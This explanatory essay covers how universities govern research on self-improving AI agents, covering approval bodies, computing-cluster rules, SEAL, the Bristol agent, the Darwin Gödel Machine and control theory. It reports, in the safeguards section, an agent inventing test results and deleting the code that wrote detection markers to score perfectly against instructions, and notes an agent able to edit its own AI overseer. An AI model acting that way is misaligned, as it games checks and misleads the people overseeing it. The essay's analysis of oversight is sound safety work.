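# Governing university research on self-learning and hard-to-control AI systems

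## The research in question and who decides on it in a university

Universities build and study artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn while people are using them, rewrite their own code or work for hours without supervision. Governing this research means deciding which projects may go ahead, what precautions they need and who answers for them. The two worries behind it are that somebody could use the results to cause harm and that a system could act in ways its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. Medicine and microbiology have had committees for comparable decisions since the 1970s, but computer science has mostly done without them, partly because a program on a laboratory machine rarely hurt anybody.

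Who in a university would have to approve the following experiment? Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software on its own, can improve itself. One evening she starts it on the university's computing cluster, a shared set of powerful machines, and goes home. Overnight the agent attempts programming exercises, reviews its failures, edits its own source code and tries again with the edited version. By morning she has a family tree of program versions and a score for each.

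The student is invented, but the experiment is close to a real one. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that solved 50.8% of a set of 60 programming exercises. After 200 test runs and 24 rounds of self-editing, its best descendant solved 93.2%. The run took about 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, so it would fill a weekend rather than a night. On a set of repairs to real software, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 78.3% in 96 hours. The team, at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and in Munich, could afford few repeat runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the improvement is probably real.

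### What the system consists of

The research centres on an AI model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. This model turns text into more text or code. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a narrower job.

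Liu and colleagues used neither sort of training. They kept the model's weights fixed and let the agent change the software around the model. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a code interpreter or a browser, that carries out many steps without a person approving each one. The surrounding software, often called the scaffold, holds the instructions and tools and controls when to call the model.

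The risk depends partly on whether the agent changes its weights or its scaffold. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, reported an earlier experiment of this kind from the University of Bristol and the company iGent AI. They thought that editing the scaffold alone could improve an agent only to a limited extent, and expected a system that also updated its own weights to be riskier. Anyone reviewing the student's plan would therefore want to know early on whether she lets the agent change its scaffold, its weights or both.

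Qwen is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run or alter the model. The Munich and Chinese researchers ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Their agents worked in containers (isolated compartments on a machine) with no network access, and could read the host machine's files but not change them.

### Who can permit, shape or stop the project

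A doctoral student's supervisor decides first. The supervisor is usually a principal investigator (PI), the academic who leads a project and controls its money. The PI judges whether the question is worth asking and whether the method is sound, and can reject the project without anyone else's approval. Control over computing accounts adds to this power. At the University of California, Merced, the computing group CIRT grants access to particular job queues according to the PI's affiliations, and only the PI can ask to move a user to another project account. The PI is the best-informed person in the chain who can check for hazards, but also the least independent, because they want the project to produce a result.

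The department admits the student, reviews her progress and examines her thesis. It can refuse her a place or a degree, but departments seldom read the protocols for individual experiments.

An ethics committee reviews research proposals, mainly for possible harm to people who take part in a study or whose data it uses. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in Britain. Where the rules require its approval, it can demand changes to a proposal or reject it. The student has no participants and her exercises are public code, so on most campuses she would have no reason to apply.

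The research office deals with grant applications, contracts and export controls. It signs for the university, so it can hold up a funded project or an outside collaboration by withholding its signature. It can't hold up an unfunded experiment with free software this way, because such an experiment doesn't need its signature.

The people who run the computing clusters do have rules for the student that were written with agents in mind, but these differ sharply between universities. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bars autonomous AI workflows from its shared cluster. Staff may end such jobs at once, and a researcher can't satisfy the requirement of human oversight by writing safeguards into the agent's instructions. The University of Southern California's *AI Coding Agents*, last updated in July 2026, says that coding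 agents are available on its two clusters behind a "safety layer". Liu and colleagues thank a public computing centre in Hesse and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology for their computing resources. The same runs on Arizona's shared cluster would break its policy as worded.

Cluster operators can also enforce their decisions faster than anyone else in the university. Under Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use Policy*, staff may kill an offending job without warning, suspend or revoke the account in serious cases, and tell the PI. But operators mostly protect the shared machine. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users to start such assistants on a compute node and never on the login nodes, through which everyone enters the system. Purdue University's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, as if they had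 typed it themselves. These rules are sensible, but operators would see little sign of an agent becoming skilled at breaking into other computers if it stayed off the login nodes and within its allotted processor time.

Arizona's reasoning comes closest to the question of control. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* page cites runaway jobs, deleted data and the difficulty of reconstructing, after an incident, what an agent did. The university's policy also accounts for the possibility that agents will circumvent safeguards. But its response is to ban one kind of machine, and nobody examines individual projects.

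IT security offices have begun to fill part of this gap. The overnight experiment could use much of Stanford University's *AI Security Framework*. Under the framework, each agent has a named owner and an identity that staff can revoke in a single action, and the deployer tests a kill switch that halts the agent immediately. But the framework describes itself as "not a policy or a mandate", and it applies to administrative data, and to research data only if they are high-risk or include health information. Public programming exercises are outside this scope, and the procedure ends at the first step for any system outside it. Within the scope, deployers certify low- and moderate-risk systems themselves, unless the tool comes from a vendor that Stanford has not approved. Existing bodies, such as the IRB and the Office of Research, remain responsible for research design.

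Funders can set conditions before they pay and stop paying later. German federal and state ministries financed the centres that Liu and colleagues used, and the paper includes the customary declaration that the funding bodies did not help design the methods and experiments. Such declarations protect scientific independence, but this one also suggests that no funder shaped the precautions.

Publishers have weak control over research because they review it last. A conference can reject a paper, but by then the experiment has run and the code may already be public. *Mendel Gödel Machine* builds on *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which states that its researchers complied with the code of ethics of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The paper acknowledges that stronger coding agents could be dual-use, meaning that others could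 turn legitimate results to serious harm, but the researchers themselves judged that the benefits of their work outweigh the risks.

The student needs her supervisor's agreement and a computing account, and whether the account covers the run depends on the campus. She may well need nothing else, except in countries such as China, which requires ethics review for some AI work. The various bodies involved check participants, contracts, data and the health of the cluster, but usually only she and the PI are responsible for checking whether the agent could slip out of her control.

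A researcher can also work outside the university's computing cluster. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* describes an agent that runs on the researcher's own computer and sends code and data to an outside company's model. Nothing runs on Aalto's cluster in this case, so its operators have no job to stop.

### Which models a university can get hold of

This research matters even though universities cannot train the most capable systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels the estimate speculative. If each of the eight processors in the self-editing experiment sustained 400 trillion operations a second, together they would need roughly 650 years to perform that many.

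Research on agents doesn't require such training. A laboratory can pay by use for access to a company's model, as Robeyns and colleagues did. Their agent ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini for some of the reasoning. Fifteen rounds of self-editing cost about $7,000, which many research groups could afford, and a single round could take around an hour. Over those rounds, the agent's success rate on 50 software-repair tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

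The laboratory can instead download an open-weight model, and the best of these are not far behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released in November; it grows between releases and shrinks with each new one. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

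Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. In cybersecurity, which matters more to the risk of agents breaking out of a sandbox, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, half a year or slightly more behind the closed frontier. The gap may grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects a lag of up to nine months for Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models. It cites tighter access to chips and new defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Raschka's later measurement doesn't yet support that projection.

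These months hardly matter for the student. The Qwen model that took an agent from 50.8% to 93.2% has 35 billion parameters and was never a frontier system. When Liu and colleagues froze the improved scaffold and connected it to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the combination solved 96.9% of all 225 exercises. The scaffold is software that anyone can copy, and it works with models that the university never worked with. A reviewer who approved the project because the model was small would have missed this.

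Renting and downloading also leave different people in control. A company that rents out its model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close the account. Once a laboratory has downloaded the weights, no outsider can do any of that. University rules can unintentionally push researchers towards downloading, the option with less outside supervision. The Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle, for instance, forbids calls from its cluster to outside AI models unless the researcher has a documented exception. It does so for a good reason, data security. A downloaded model that sends nothing out avoids that concern, though the centre bans DeepSeek's models by name.

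### Using AI, studying AI and leaving research to AI

University rules for "AI in research" usually cover AI used as a tool, as when a historian has a model summarise letters or a chemist has one draft a grant application. The main concerns are accuracy, honesty about authorship and confidential data, and the person who used the tool is responsible for the result. Stanford University's *Report of the AI at Stanford Advisory Committee* is typical. Its section on research covers authorship, misconduct, writing and reviewing proposals, and training data. In its general principles, the committee also asks for a clear line of responsibility for every AI system used or created at Stanford, and for plans to re-engage human control when a system fails. Its recommendations are not binding, as The Stanford Daily's *Committee proposes ‘golden rule’ in AI use* (2025) reported.

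Research about AI studies the AI system itself. A student may write every word of her thesis without help, and satisfy every rule on authorship, while building an agent that edits its own code. The concern in that case is what she builds and releases. Most research about AI does not raise this concern. A study of bias in an image-sorting program, for example, has its own ethical problems, but the program will not spread on its own.

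Letting an AI system carry out research is different again, because people hand over decisions that a researcher would otherwise make, such as what to try next and when a result is good enough. In the self-editing experiments, by contrast, people still chose the exercises, the scoring and the budget. Research carried out by an AI system can be in any field and carries that field's hazards, such as those of chemistry.

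A single project can involve all of this. If the student has a coding assistant tidy her scripts, she is using AI as a tool. Her project is also research about AI, because she is studying an agent, and if she later lets that agent choose and run its own experiments, she is delegating part of the research to it. Rules written for one of these situations fit the others badly. A duty to disclose AI-written text does nothing to control a self-editing agent. Arizona's ban stops the student even if her sandbox is excellent, and it also stops a biologist who only wants an agent to process microscope images overnight.

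*Infinity Machine* (2026) gives an example of how to supervise an agent that both does research and edits its own scaffold. Every attempt runs in a fresh container with the network off by default. Scoring takes place in a separate sandbox, and the agent cannot see the hidden test questions or the scoring code. A run ends if it exceeds a spending cap. If a self-edit brings a suspiciously large gain, the system holds it for review instead of adopting it. The developers report no attempt to escape or to read the hidden tests, but they found that two scoring programs written by the human operator remained exploitable for a full round before they were repaired. Supervisors of such projects need to check the scoring code before the run starts, because gains from exploiting it would look like ordinary improvement to someone who reads only the scores.

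## Self-learning, self-modifying and self-improving systems

Researchers use the terms self-learning, self-modifying and self-improving loosely, and often interchangeably. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) groups together systems that revise their own answers, adapt their scaffolds during use, train on data they generated or carry out AI research. This puts a model that corrects a mistake in its own essay in the same group as one that runs experiments on other models. A university can't write one rule for all these systems. It has to know what changes in each system, who chose the goal of the change, who or what accepts it, and whether anyone can undo it.

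### From a fixed model to recursive self-improvement

A fixed model keeps the same weights, instructions and surrounding software while people use it. Its answers depend on the input, including what the user has already written in the conversation, which can look like learning. But the model starts each new conversation from the same state.

A self-learning system changes its behaviour in response to data it receives while in use. A simple example is an email filter that adjusts its weights whenever a user marks a message as spam. A chatbot that stores notes about its users and reads them in later conversations also qualifies, even though its weights stay fixed.

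A self-modifying system changes its own code, parameters or instructions. The term is more useful when limited to systems whose own output specifies the change. Otherwise it would include the spam filter, which updates its parameters using an equation that a programmer chose. A coding agent meets the narrower definition when it writes a new search tool and installs it in its own scaffold. The chatbot with its notes is a borderline case, because the model selects what to write down. An agent that deletes half its code by mistake is also self-modifying, because the change doesn't have to be an improvement.

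A self-improving system is a self-modifying system whose changes raise its measured performance. Somebody has to choose the measure, and a system that scores higher on it may have become worse in ways that nobody measured.

Recursive self-improvement means that each improved version is also better at making the next improvement. Let S(v) be the score of version v on the chosen tasks, and let M(v) be its skill at making improvements. Researchers could measure M(v) by having v edit a standard agent and recording how far that agent's score rises. Ordinary self-improvement from version n to version n + 1 requires only that S(vₙ₊₁) > S(vₙ), while recursive self-improvement also requires that M(vₙ₊₁) > M(vₙ). Measuring M takes a separate experiment, since results tables routinely report only S.

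Even a rising M does not necessarily lead to runaway growth, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. If successive rounds add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20. Theorists have long argued about this. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection of rival definitions, includes a "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 idea of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the improvement in a mind gained by spending mental work and computing power on its design. Observing that a program edits itself does not show how large those returns are.

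Policy definitions vary in strictness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires that the system become meaningfully more capable and that the improved version make further improvements, in a compounding loop. Anthropic's definition, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (October 2026), requires that a system design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". An agent that needs a person to choose its tests does not meet Anthropic's definition, however quickly its scores rise, but it might meet the institute's.

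| Case | What changes | Who chooses the goal | Who or what accepts a change | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Nothing during use | The developer | No change to accept | Nothing to reverse |
| Self-learning system | Weights or stored memory | The developer | An update rule that people wrote | Yes, if the operator kept an earlier copy |
| Self-modifying system | Code, weights or instructions, as the system specifies | The developer or user | The system itself, or a test that people wrote | Yes, if the earlier version is out of the system's reach |
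| Self-improving system | The same, with a rising score | Whoever chose the score | Usually an automatic test | As for any self-modifying system |
| Recursive self-improvement | The same, plus the skill of making changes | People at first, possibly the system later | Possibly the system's own judgement | In a laboratory, probably; after wide adoption, perhaps not |

The bottom row is partly speculation. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, suggested in an interview with the Harvard Gazette that people might ask each new system to refine the definition of "better" for the next one. After a few generations, the later systems could differ greatly from the one people first approved. He thought there might be ways to reverse course, but that people might not want to use them once they had come to value what the systems provided.

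### A model that writes its own training material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let a model change its weights. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage of text and writes a list of things that follow from it, which the team calls a self-edit. A program then fine-tunes the model on this list. The team asks the model questions about the passage without showing it again, so a right answer has to come from the weights.

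In symbols, a model with weights θ writes a self-edit SE, and fine-tuning turns θ into new weights θ′. The self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the model with θ′ does better on the questions, and 0 otherwise. The researchers added a second loop around this step to teach the model to write better self-edits. For each passage, the model writes five candidates, the program tests them, and the model trains on the most successful one. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts.

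The team used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with passages and questions from a public collection called SQuAD. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning, and only 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Fine-tuning on lists the model wrote without practice raised the score to 39.7%, and fine-tuning on lists it wrote after two rounds of practice raised it to 47.0%. Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. Practice helped less when the researchers fed in 200 passages at once. The model then scored 43.8% with practice and 41.0% without it.

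A second experiment used ARC, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids. Each self-edit was a choice from a menu of options that people had prepared, such as rotating the examples or raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, succeeded with 20% of its self-edits before training and 72.5% after. The test covered only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% is 29 out of 40. The team had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with the best settings known from earlier human work. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to choose its own training settings, but weak evidence for broader claims.

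SEAL is self-modifying, because the model's own text determines how its weights change, and it is self-improving on the two measures the team chose. Whether it is recursive depends on which loop one looks at. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that the SQuAD test measures whether a passage's content gets into the weights. It doesn't measure whether one edit makes the model better at absorbing the next passage. The outer loop does train that skill, but it follows a human-written procedure, and the gains shrank after two rounds.

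People still made most of the decisions in this experiment. They supplied the questions, the answers and the form of the self-edit. In the follow-up, the model was told to write its own templates for self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could also write its own test questions, so that the method would work on text without ready-made ones. That would look like a small technical change in a project plan, but the model would then be writing the test used to evaluate it.

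A single edit should be easy to undo, because the researchers trained small add-on sets of weights, called low-rank adapters, which an operator can remove if they are still separate from the model. But over a long series of edits, in which the researchers fed the model one passage after another, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They measured only the loss of facts, but a model that loses facts this way might also lose habits that its developer trained into it, such as refusing dangerous requests. A safety test done before the run is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave afterwards. Zittrain raised a related concern about systems that change their weights in response to the output of other systems, a problem that nobody can find by testing one model alone before its release.

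### Agents that edit their own code

The University of Bristol's agent keeps its weights fixed and edits its scaffold. Each round of its loop begins with the version with the highest utility so far. This version reviews its predecessors' records, picks something to improve and writes the new code. The loop then tests the new version on a series of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and adds it to the archive whatever its result.

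Robeyns and colleagues chose the goal by writing a formula for utility:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

The formula caps cost at ten dollars and time at 300 seconds per problem, and it halves the utility of an agent that runs out of time. This is a reasonable way to reward an agent for working well, cheaply and quickly. However, an agent that gave up on a problem at once, at almost no cost, would earn nearly 0.5, almost as much as one that solved the problem but used nearly all its money and time. Success rates rose over the run, so the agent evidently didn't settle for giving up. Still, a reviewer can find this sort of loophole by checking the formula by hand before the experiment starts.

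The agent improved unevenly. On 50 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, it reached 47% in round 9, fell to 27% in round 13 and peaked at 53% in round 14. The last version scored 51%. Each task counts for two percentage points, so luck could easily move a score by several. On LiveCodeBench, which uses competition-style programming problems, the score rose only from 65% to 71%.

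Much of the early gain came from better tools for editing files. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which held it back under the five-minute limit. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model was already strong, the scaffold edits achieved little. The team hoped that better coding would lead to better self-edits, so that the gains would compound. The scores can't show whether this happened, because they are consistent with a rise in both S and M or in S alone.

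*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison that bears on M. The team worked at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI. The paper is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the team tested rewrites instead. They also kept many variants of the system, an idea borrowed from Darwin.

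The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, a selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting child goes into the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't outperform its parent. Some of the best agents descended from versions that had done worse than their predecessors. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded those versions.

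The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score first rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks. The same two agents scored 14.2% and 30.7% on the full benchmark, a smaller gain that shows how scores from small samples can mislead. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run. With that model, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 repair tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

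For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the first agent made all the edits and never benefited from the improved code. Its offspring got better at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system, in which improved agents did the editing, kept improving, which is some evidence for recursive self-improvement. The recursion was limited, though, because the model's weights stayed fixed and the agents couldn't change the program that chose parents and maintained the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

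Newer systems have removed some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task. Reviewers can't examine the final version of such a system before someone is using it.

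*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), another survey, collects the reported scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent improved from 70.6% to 75.4%, and MemCoder, which learns from a project's history of code changes, improved from 68.4% to 77.8%. These gains are smaller than those of the 2025 projects, but they start from much higher scores, which leave less room for improvement. The teams used different models and sometimes different subsets of the tasks, so the systems can't be reliably ranked by gain.

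### Safeguards and a gamed score

Zhang and colleagues took more precautions than most teams in this field describe. Their agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and could change only their own Python code. The archive preserved every version, so the researchers could trace a change to its origin and go back to an earlier agent. They monitored scores and code changes, found no sign of malicious behaviour and didn't use the evolved agents on real software. But the system tested and accepted its own changes without human intervention. The team also noted that the study needed no IRB approval because it involved no human subjects or personal data.

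The researchers found that the model's output sometimes included made-up results for software tests that it had never run. They wanted to know whether the system could correct this fault itself, so they started a separate run of 150 rounds with a new score. The scaffold put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, the scoring program counted that as a faked tool call. An agent that never faked a call and used tools in every exchange with the model would score 2.0.

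One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, for example by removing fabricated tool output from its text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The scoring program then had nothing to detect, and the model could go on inventing test results. The team had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see these functions.

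By the definition above, the winning agent had improved itself, because its changes raised its measured performance. A committee that saw only the scores would have picked it over the honest agent. The researchers caught the trick because they read the code, which is feasible for two modifications but much less so for 150. As with the faulty scoring programs in *Infinity Machine*, the flaw was in the measurement, so a more secure sandbox would not have helped.

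The Bristol agent had a different kind of safeguard, an AI overseer. This second model process checks on the running agent every 30 seconds. It can message the agent if the agent seems stuck or off course, and can stop it in serious cases. People can follow every step through a web page. But Robeyns and colleagues state that the oversight mechanisms, like the tools, were open to self-improvement. The agent could therefore edit its own overseer's code. They report no case of the agent weakening the overseer, but a reviewer should want that code stored where the agent can't write to it.

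The Bristol team proposes adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that a new version has to pass them before it makes further edits. This seems right, and the tests would take little compute compared with the rest of the run. But the agent would have a reason to game the safety tests too, so people would still have to read some of the code. The team considers observation alone clearly inadequate for systems that also update their weights.

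### What two proposed rules would catch

In January 2017, AI researchers and entrepreneurs met at Asilomar in California and adopted 23 principles for the field. Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

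A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, went further. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Neither text is law, but a university could model its rules on either, so it matters how they would affect ordinary work.

Ordinary training improves a model's weights, but engineers start it and a fixed algorithm calculates the changes. In automated hyperparameter search, which is almost as common, a program tries many training settings, such as different learning rates, and keeps the ones that work best. This improves the model but not the search program. Neither process is recursive, so the Asilomar principle does not apply to either.

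The 2024 line is harder to apply because "approval" could mean two things. If starting a run counts as approving it, the rule forbids almost nothing in a university, since somebody started every one of these experiments. If a person has to approve each change, the rule forbids all three university projects as their teams ran them. It might also forbid ordinary training, which makes enormous numbers of small changes, unless a model in training doesn't count as improving "itself".

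| Activity | Asilomar principle 22 | 2024 line, if approving the run is enough | 2024 line, if a person must approve each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Does not apply | Allows it | Allows it only if training is not "self"-improvement |
| Hyperparameter search | Does not apply | Allows it | Allows it only if the search is not part of the system |
| SEAL | Probably does not apply | Allows it | Forbids it |
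| Bristol agent | Applies if the gains could be rapid | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Applies if the gains could be rapid | Allows it | Forbids it |

"Assistance" is no clearer. People assisted in a sense by building the sandboxes and choosing the benchmarks, but nobody helped the agents write their edits. The word "copy" is also a problem, because the Darwin Gödel Machine makes an altered copy of an agent in every round, inside a sandbox where copying is harmless. The rule seems to be aimed at the danger of a system copying itself onto machines its operators don't control.

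The Asilomar principle selects projects better. It covers the two agents that researchers designed to build on their own improvements, and it excludes routine work. However, it does not define its key terms. A rise from 20% to 50% in two weeks is rapid for a benchmark score, but a frozen model limits how far the score can rise. It is also unclear whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's precautions were "strict", given that no person approved the edits. The principle also depends on what a system was designed to do. A laboratory that uses coding agents to build its next model, which then writes the code for the one after that, may have a recursive loop that nobody intended to design.

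Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), writing for the Federation of German Scientists in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly complained that the principles use numerous undefined legal terms, and asked who would have the right to define them. They found the wording of principle 22 appropriate to its subject, but objected that it lets research on "strong" AI (systems with a general ability to learn and to develop on their own) continue under controls and never considers a ban. They also criticized the conference's rule of adopting a principle only if 90% agreed, because they thought a precautionary approach would instead require 90% agreement to the technology.

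Their own definition of recursion is stricter than most. It requires a system to improve its code so that the next version can make improvements that were impossible for earlier ones. None of the three university projects has shown this. An agent with a better file editor works faster and makes fewer mistakes, but the original agent might have found the same improvements with more time.

For a university that wants to use such definitions to trigger review, the 2024 line would work best if it also covered changes specified by the system's own output and limited approval of a run to a stated number of rounds and a stated set of files. The student in the overnight experiment could comply with those terms, but a duty to approve each edit would require her to stay up all night.

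The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment. The Act's introductory text explains adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that allow a system to change while in use. Because of the word "may", both fixed and learning models can be AI systems under the Act, so adaptiveness alone doesn't separate the risky systems from the rest.

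The phrase "while in use" also suits research poorly, quite apart from the Act's exemption for scientific work. It describes what a product does after release, but a university has to decide about experiments that take place before any release. A spam filter that learns from its users is adaptive under this wording, and so would be Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools during a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine made all its changes in the laboratory, so an evolved agent that somebody later deployed without the self-editing loop would not be adaptive.

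### How far AI now automates AI research

The university projects automate one step in AI research, the improvement of a scaffold or training data against a test that people chose. Companies are automating more. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, October 2026) introduces a taxonomy of activities that bear on recursive self-improvement and concludes that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research. But no system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's strict definition has therefore not happened yet, at least not publicly.

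The most common evidence for automation is the share of code that AI writes. Several leading companies report that AI generates most of their new code, but these self-reported figures don't measure research progress. AI could write all of a laboratory's code while people supplied every idea, or write little of it but suggest the one change that mattered. Sarma and colleagues list more informative measures, which nobody reports systematically: how much of the work AI has taken over, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of a new model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated.

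*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how observers interpret the same facts differently. Some see the early stages of the feedback loop that computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964, when he predicted an "intelligence explosion" once people had built a machine smarter than themselves. Others see ordinary tools in a process that people still direct. Better data might settle part of this dispute, but according to CSET, almost all the available evidence comes from patchy information that companies choose to release. Recent AI transparency laws don't focus on the automation of research.

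The companies' claims vary in strength. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Anthropic has described three possible futures: AI remains less capable than the best human engineers, it speeds up software engineering while people keep control of research, or it becomes able to improve itself. Anthropic thinks the second outcome is the most likely. Sakana AI, which worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and on the AI Scientist, a system that drafts whole research papers, has opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. All these organisations sell AI or raise money for it, so they have reasons to make progress sound fast, but they also see results that outsiders don't.

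Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that anyone with a firm timetable struck him as "deluded or selling something". He added that some of the boldest predictions of 10 or 15 years ago have come true, and that many leaders of AI companies believe they are close. A university can reasonably plan for more automation without accepting any particular timetable.

The risk of someone tampering with a research agent doesn't depend on the date. Research agents inside companies have a trusted employee's access to the most sensitive code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of later systems. University agents usually have access to less that is worth stealing, but the same kind of attack is possible wherever one agent's output becomes part of the next agent. If somebody tampers with an early version in an archive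 of 80, its descendants may inherit the flaw. Returning to last week's version will remove the flaw only if the tampering happened after that version was made.

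## What controllability means

People usually call a system controllable if they can direct it, correct it and stop it. A committee reviewing research on a self-modifying agent needs a more exact definition, particularly in China, where controllability is a criterion in the review of AI research. An operator may be able to stop a program without knowing what it is doing, or may stop it an hour after a copy has reached an outside computer. Whether the operator has control in such cases depends on the definition, and engineers, standards bodies, philosophers and computer scientists have each defined control differently.

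### Steering a system in control theory

The oldest exact definition belongs to control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats. Engineers describe a system by its state, a list of numbers such as an aircraft's height and speed, and write down how the state changes from one step to the next. In the simplest case,

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t and u(t) is the operator's input. The matrix A describes how the state changes without any input, and B describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if the operator can move it from any state to any other through some series of inputs. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a simple test for this. For a state of n numbers, the test uses the matrix formed by placing B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which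 means the inputs can push the state in n independent directions.

Suppose the state consists of two numbers. The first grows by 10% at every step, the second shrinks by 10%, and the operator's input adds only to the second. In symbols, A = diag(1.1, 0.9) and B = (0, 1). Then AB = (0, 0.9), and the matrix [B, AB] has rank 1 because both columns point in the same direction. The operator can set the second number to any value in a single step. But whatever she does, after ten steps the first number will be about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) times its starting value. If her screen showed only the second number, she would wrongly think she controlled the whole state.

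If the input now adds to both numbers, then B = (1, 1). The columns are (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9), and the rank is 2. If both numbers start at 1, an input of −2 followed by an input of 0.99 brings both to zero. One input can steer two quantities if they respond differently over time.

Kalman's test doesn't measure harm. If the operator could reach only the growing number, the system would still fail the test, although the other number would shrink to about a third of its starting value in ten steps without her help. The test also places no limit on the size of inputs. In the rank 2 example, the first number starts at 1 and gains 0.1 in the first step. If the operator can add or subtract at most 0.05 per step, she can cancel only half of that gain, so the number keeps growing even though the system passes the test. She also has to know the state to choose her inputs, and whether she can determine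 it is a separate property called observability.

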